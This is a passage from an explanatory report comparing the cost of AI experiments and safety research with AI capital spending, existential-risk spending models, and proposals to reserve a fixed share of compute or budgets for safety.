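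Some AI experiments would cost more than the average cancer replication. For example, detecting a one-point difference between two agents on 500 tasks would cost about $66,200 in model use alone.

An AI result also needs rechecking as models change, whereas the biology behind a sound cancer finding should be the same in ten years. Repeating the $5,500 study on new models every three months for about two and a half years would cost as much as one cancer replication.

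The cancer project found that the typical effect it could measure was 85% smaller than in the original paper. Without that result, other laboratories and drug companies might have spent far more than $2 million following up the original findings. Psychology's best-known replication project, which repeated 100 studies and published its results in 2015, is harder to compare by cost. Many of its roughly 270 authors gave their time, so a figure for its grants would leave out most of the work.

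### What companies are investing

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together expect to spend $720–740 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Amazon expects to spend the most, at $220 billion. The four companies spent over $210 billion between July and September, 84% more than in the same months of 2025.

Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) gives a slightly higher figure of $794 billion, the average of analysts' forecasts for the US hyperscalers (the companies that run the largest data centres). The round $800 billion comes from this figure, but Goldman Sachs warns against treating it as the total for AI. Some of the money pays for things other than AI or goes to projects abroad, and the figure omits private companies and foreign ones.

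To get a better estimate, the bank's economists subtracted what the hyperscalers had spent in 2022, before the AI boom, and added spending by other companies in the United States and Asia. The result was $1 trillion worldwide, including $581 billion in the United States. Two other methods, one based on suppliers' profits and the other on government and trade data, gave similar totals.

A $4 million programme is 0.0005% of $800 billion, 0.0004% of $1 trillion and 0.0007% of $581 billion, so the choice between these figures makes little difference to the comparison.

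Private investment is a separate measure, and adding it to capital spending could count some money twice. Our World in Data's *External funding for privately held AI companies* (2026) explains one widely used series, which covers venture capital, private equity and takeovers. The series excludes companies' internal research, their capital spending and everything at publicly traded companies. For example, a start-up might raise $1 billion, which this series would count, and use it to rent computers that a cloud company has already recorded as capital spending.

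Neither measure shows what companies spend on developing models, which would be the most natural comparison. Data centres also serve paying customers. Gan reports that in one frontier laboratory's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of computing costs were for something other than serving paying customers, so research can take up a very large share. But outsiders rarely get such a clear breakdown.

### From "small share" to "too little"

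The testing programme would cost 0.0005% of the cloud companies' capital spending, or half a cent for every $1,000. The companies spend $4 million in less than three minutes. However, these comparisons don't show that $4 million is too little.

One problem is that the share can fall even when the research hasn't changed. Suppose a country spent exactly the right amount on AI experiments in 2025. If capital spending then rose by 84% and research spending stayed the same, the share would fall by nearly half. The country might need more experiments in 2026 to test new models, but the number of new models does not rise in step with the number of chips.

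The share also doesn't set a limit on spending, because a much larger programme could still seem small by comparison. A programme ten times as large would cost 0.005% of capital spending. At 0.5%, research would cost $4 billion a year, nearly half the NSF's entire budget.

A team needs the same number of attempts to measure how often a model solves a ten-disk puzzle whether the model's owner spent $1 billion or $100 billion on data centres.

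A better argument for funding these experiments is that the more money and trust people put into AI, the more they lose if they are wrong about what it can do. Suppose that relying on a false belief about how models reason would cost businesses or governments $1 billion. A $4 million programme would pay for itself if it had a 0.4% chance each year of preventing that mistake. At a 0.1% chance, the expected saving would be only $1 million, less than the programme's cost.

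This makes the size of AI investment relevant, but it doesn't show who should pay, since a company with $1 billion at risk could buy its own tests.

### What the answers could be worth

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) tries to calculate what society should pay to avoid a catastrophe that kills everyone. US agencies usually value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than US income per head of about $85,000.

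For a rough estimate of how much to spend, Jones uses this formula:

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Here s is the share of national income spent on reducing the risk. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones uses 0.01 for effectiveness, 1% for the risk, and 180 for the value of life. The last figure is 180 because $10 million is about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. Their product is 1.8%.

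In the full model, each extra dollar achieves less than the one before. The main case assumes that spending can remove at most half of the risk, and that spending a full year's national income would remove half of that removable part. The best amount to spend is then 15.8% of national income every year for ten years. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best amount averaged 8.1% across the simulations, and it was at least 1% in about two-thirds of them.

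One per cent of US national income is more than $310 billion a year, over half of what Goldman Sachs expects the United States to invest in AI in 2026. Jones told Gilson (2026) that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

In a third of the simulations, the best choice was to spend nothing, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. In the main case, the first dollar buys about $3 of expected benefit. It would buy only 30 cents if the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, or if spending were ten times less effective.

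The model therefore depends heavily on effectiveness, for which Jones had no direct evidence. The simulations drew it at random from a wide range. A reader of the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (more than a thousandfold) asked how much risk each dollar removes, and noted that many people who work on AI risk accuse others in the field of making it worse. If some of these accusations are right, part of the money increases the risk, and Jones's simulations leave out that possibility.

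The link to catastrophe is even less certain for experiments on reasoning, especially puzzle studies. Justifying all such work with a calculation about human extinction would be a mistake. Most small experiments need only a modest benefit to be worth a few thousand dollars.

### Neglect and the capacity to spend

Paying to answer a question achieves little if other people will soon answer it anyway. Bengio and Hinton's group argue that safety problems are neglected and that bigger models will not solve them automatically. The problems they list include understanding how AI systems make decisions and testing what the systems can do. Watney cites one small early effort, a $1 million programme for defensive cybersecurity research that OpenAI started in 2023, and calls it "orders of magnitude too small".

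The sceptics' best reply is that grants for AI safety more than tripled in a year, if the 2026 forecast is right. The increase alone, about $1.2 billion, would pay for 300 of the testing programmes. A funder who wanted to fill a gap would need to show that this kind of experiment was still short of money. That may well be true of basic research on reasoning, since most of the new funders choose projects for their connection to a risk.

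The money may also be growing faster than grantmakers' ability to spend it well. By the digest's figures, Coefficient Giving plans to give away about $14 million for each member of its AI safety staff, and the OpenAI Foundation about $125 million. Grantmakers with such small staffs are tempted to make a few very large grants, and can easily overlook a student who needs $500 for model use.

This can be an argument for more funding of a different kind. A group that already has a tested scaffold and good tasks can immediately spend another $100,000 on repeat runs, but it can't spend $10 million nearly as quickly.

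### Proposals for a fixed share

Some people would avoid these calculations by reserving a fixed share of AI spending for safety. In the best-known proposal, Bengio and colleagues called in 2023 for at least a third of AI research and development budgets. A company with a $9 billion research budget would have to spend at least $3 billion on safety, enough to pay for 750 of the testing programmes.

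The paper's three main reasons are that the hard problems need dedicated research, that few people have worked on many of them, and that preparing too late would do much more harm than preparing too early. These are good reasons to spend more, but they would support a fifth or a half just as well as a third. The paper describes the amount as comparable to what companies spend on making AI more capable, which is a judgement about balance. It does not estimate what the money would buy.

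OpenAI made a narrower promise in 2023. As Gan notes, it pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to keeping superintelligent AI under control. Because the pledge covered only existing computing power, its share of the total would fall to 2% if OpenAI's computing power grew tenfold. OpenAI disbanded the team in charge of the work in May 2024, less than a year after the promise.

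*How to pace the US frontier*, a 2026 proposal from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggests a law requiring frontier companies to devote at least 70% of their computing power to outside customers and 25% to safety research, which would leave 5% for making models more capable. The safety requirement would start at about 5%, low enough to do little harm even if companies misused all of that computing power, and rise if the research proved useful.

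Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from work on capabilities, so companies would have to publish the results and most of the code. A company that used the reserved computers to improve its products would then be paying to help its competitors. But companies might keep their best methods out of the safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the experiments less relevant. The group calls its ideas tentative and says it spent less than a week on them.

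| Proposal | Share | Share of what? | Basis for the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | At least a third | AI research and development budgets | Judgement about balance with capabilities |
| OpenAI's 2023 pledge | 20% | Computing power secured by mid-2023 | The company's own choice |
| AI Futures Project | About 5%, rising to 25% | All of a company's computing power | Start where misuse does little harm |
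| Human Genome Project | 3–5% | The project's annual budgets | The funding agencies' choice |

When funding is set as a percentage, the base can matter more than the rate. The genome project's 3–5% came to about $15–25 million a year. The same percentages of the cloud companies' capital spending would be $24–40 billion, and the upper figure is close to the NIH's whole budget. The proposed pooled fund would also be a share of capital spending, but at a rate of only 0.05%.

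The AI Futures Project's plan would do more for public experiments if companies chose its other option, donating the computing power to safety non-profits.

The laboratory in Gan's model can take computing power for safety from its customers or from its work on more capable models. Taking it from customers reduces their service now. Taking it from capabilities research delays both better models and the extra computing power that customers would get once that research was finished. In the main case, taking it from capabilities research is the smaller sacrifice if customers would get less than 63.5% of the computing power once the research was finished. The same is true if research already uses more than about 64% of computing power, as it may at the laboratory that reported 73%. A rule that fixes only the safety share leaves this choice to the company.

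The Institute for Progress, a research organization that Watney co-founded, prefers a conditional rule. Governments would decide in advance which kinds of automated AI research are dangerous and at what level. A company that passed the threshold would have an incentive to move resources from that work into safety research or into deploying existing AI. This avoids taking money from companies whose work poses little danger. But testing is needed to determine whether a model has crossed the threshold, so it needs funding before the rule takes effect.
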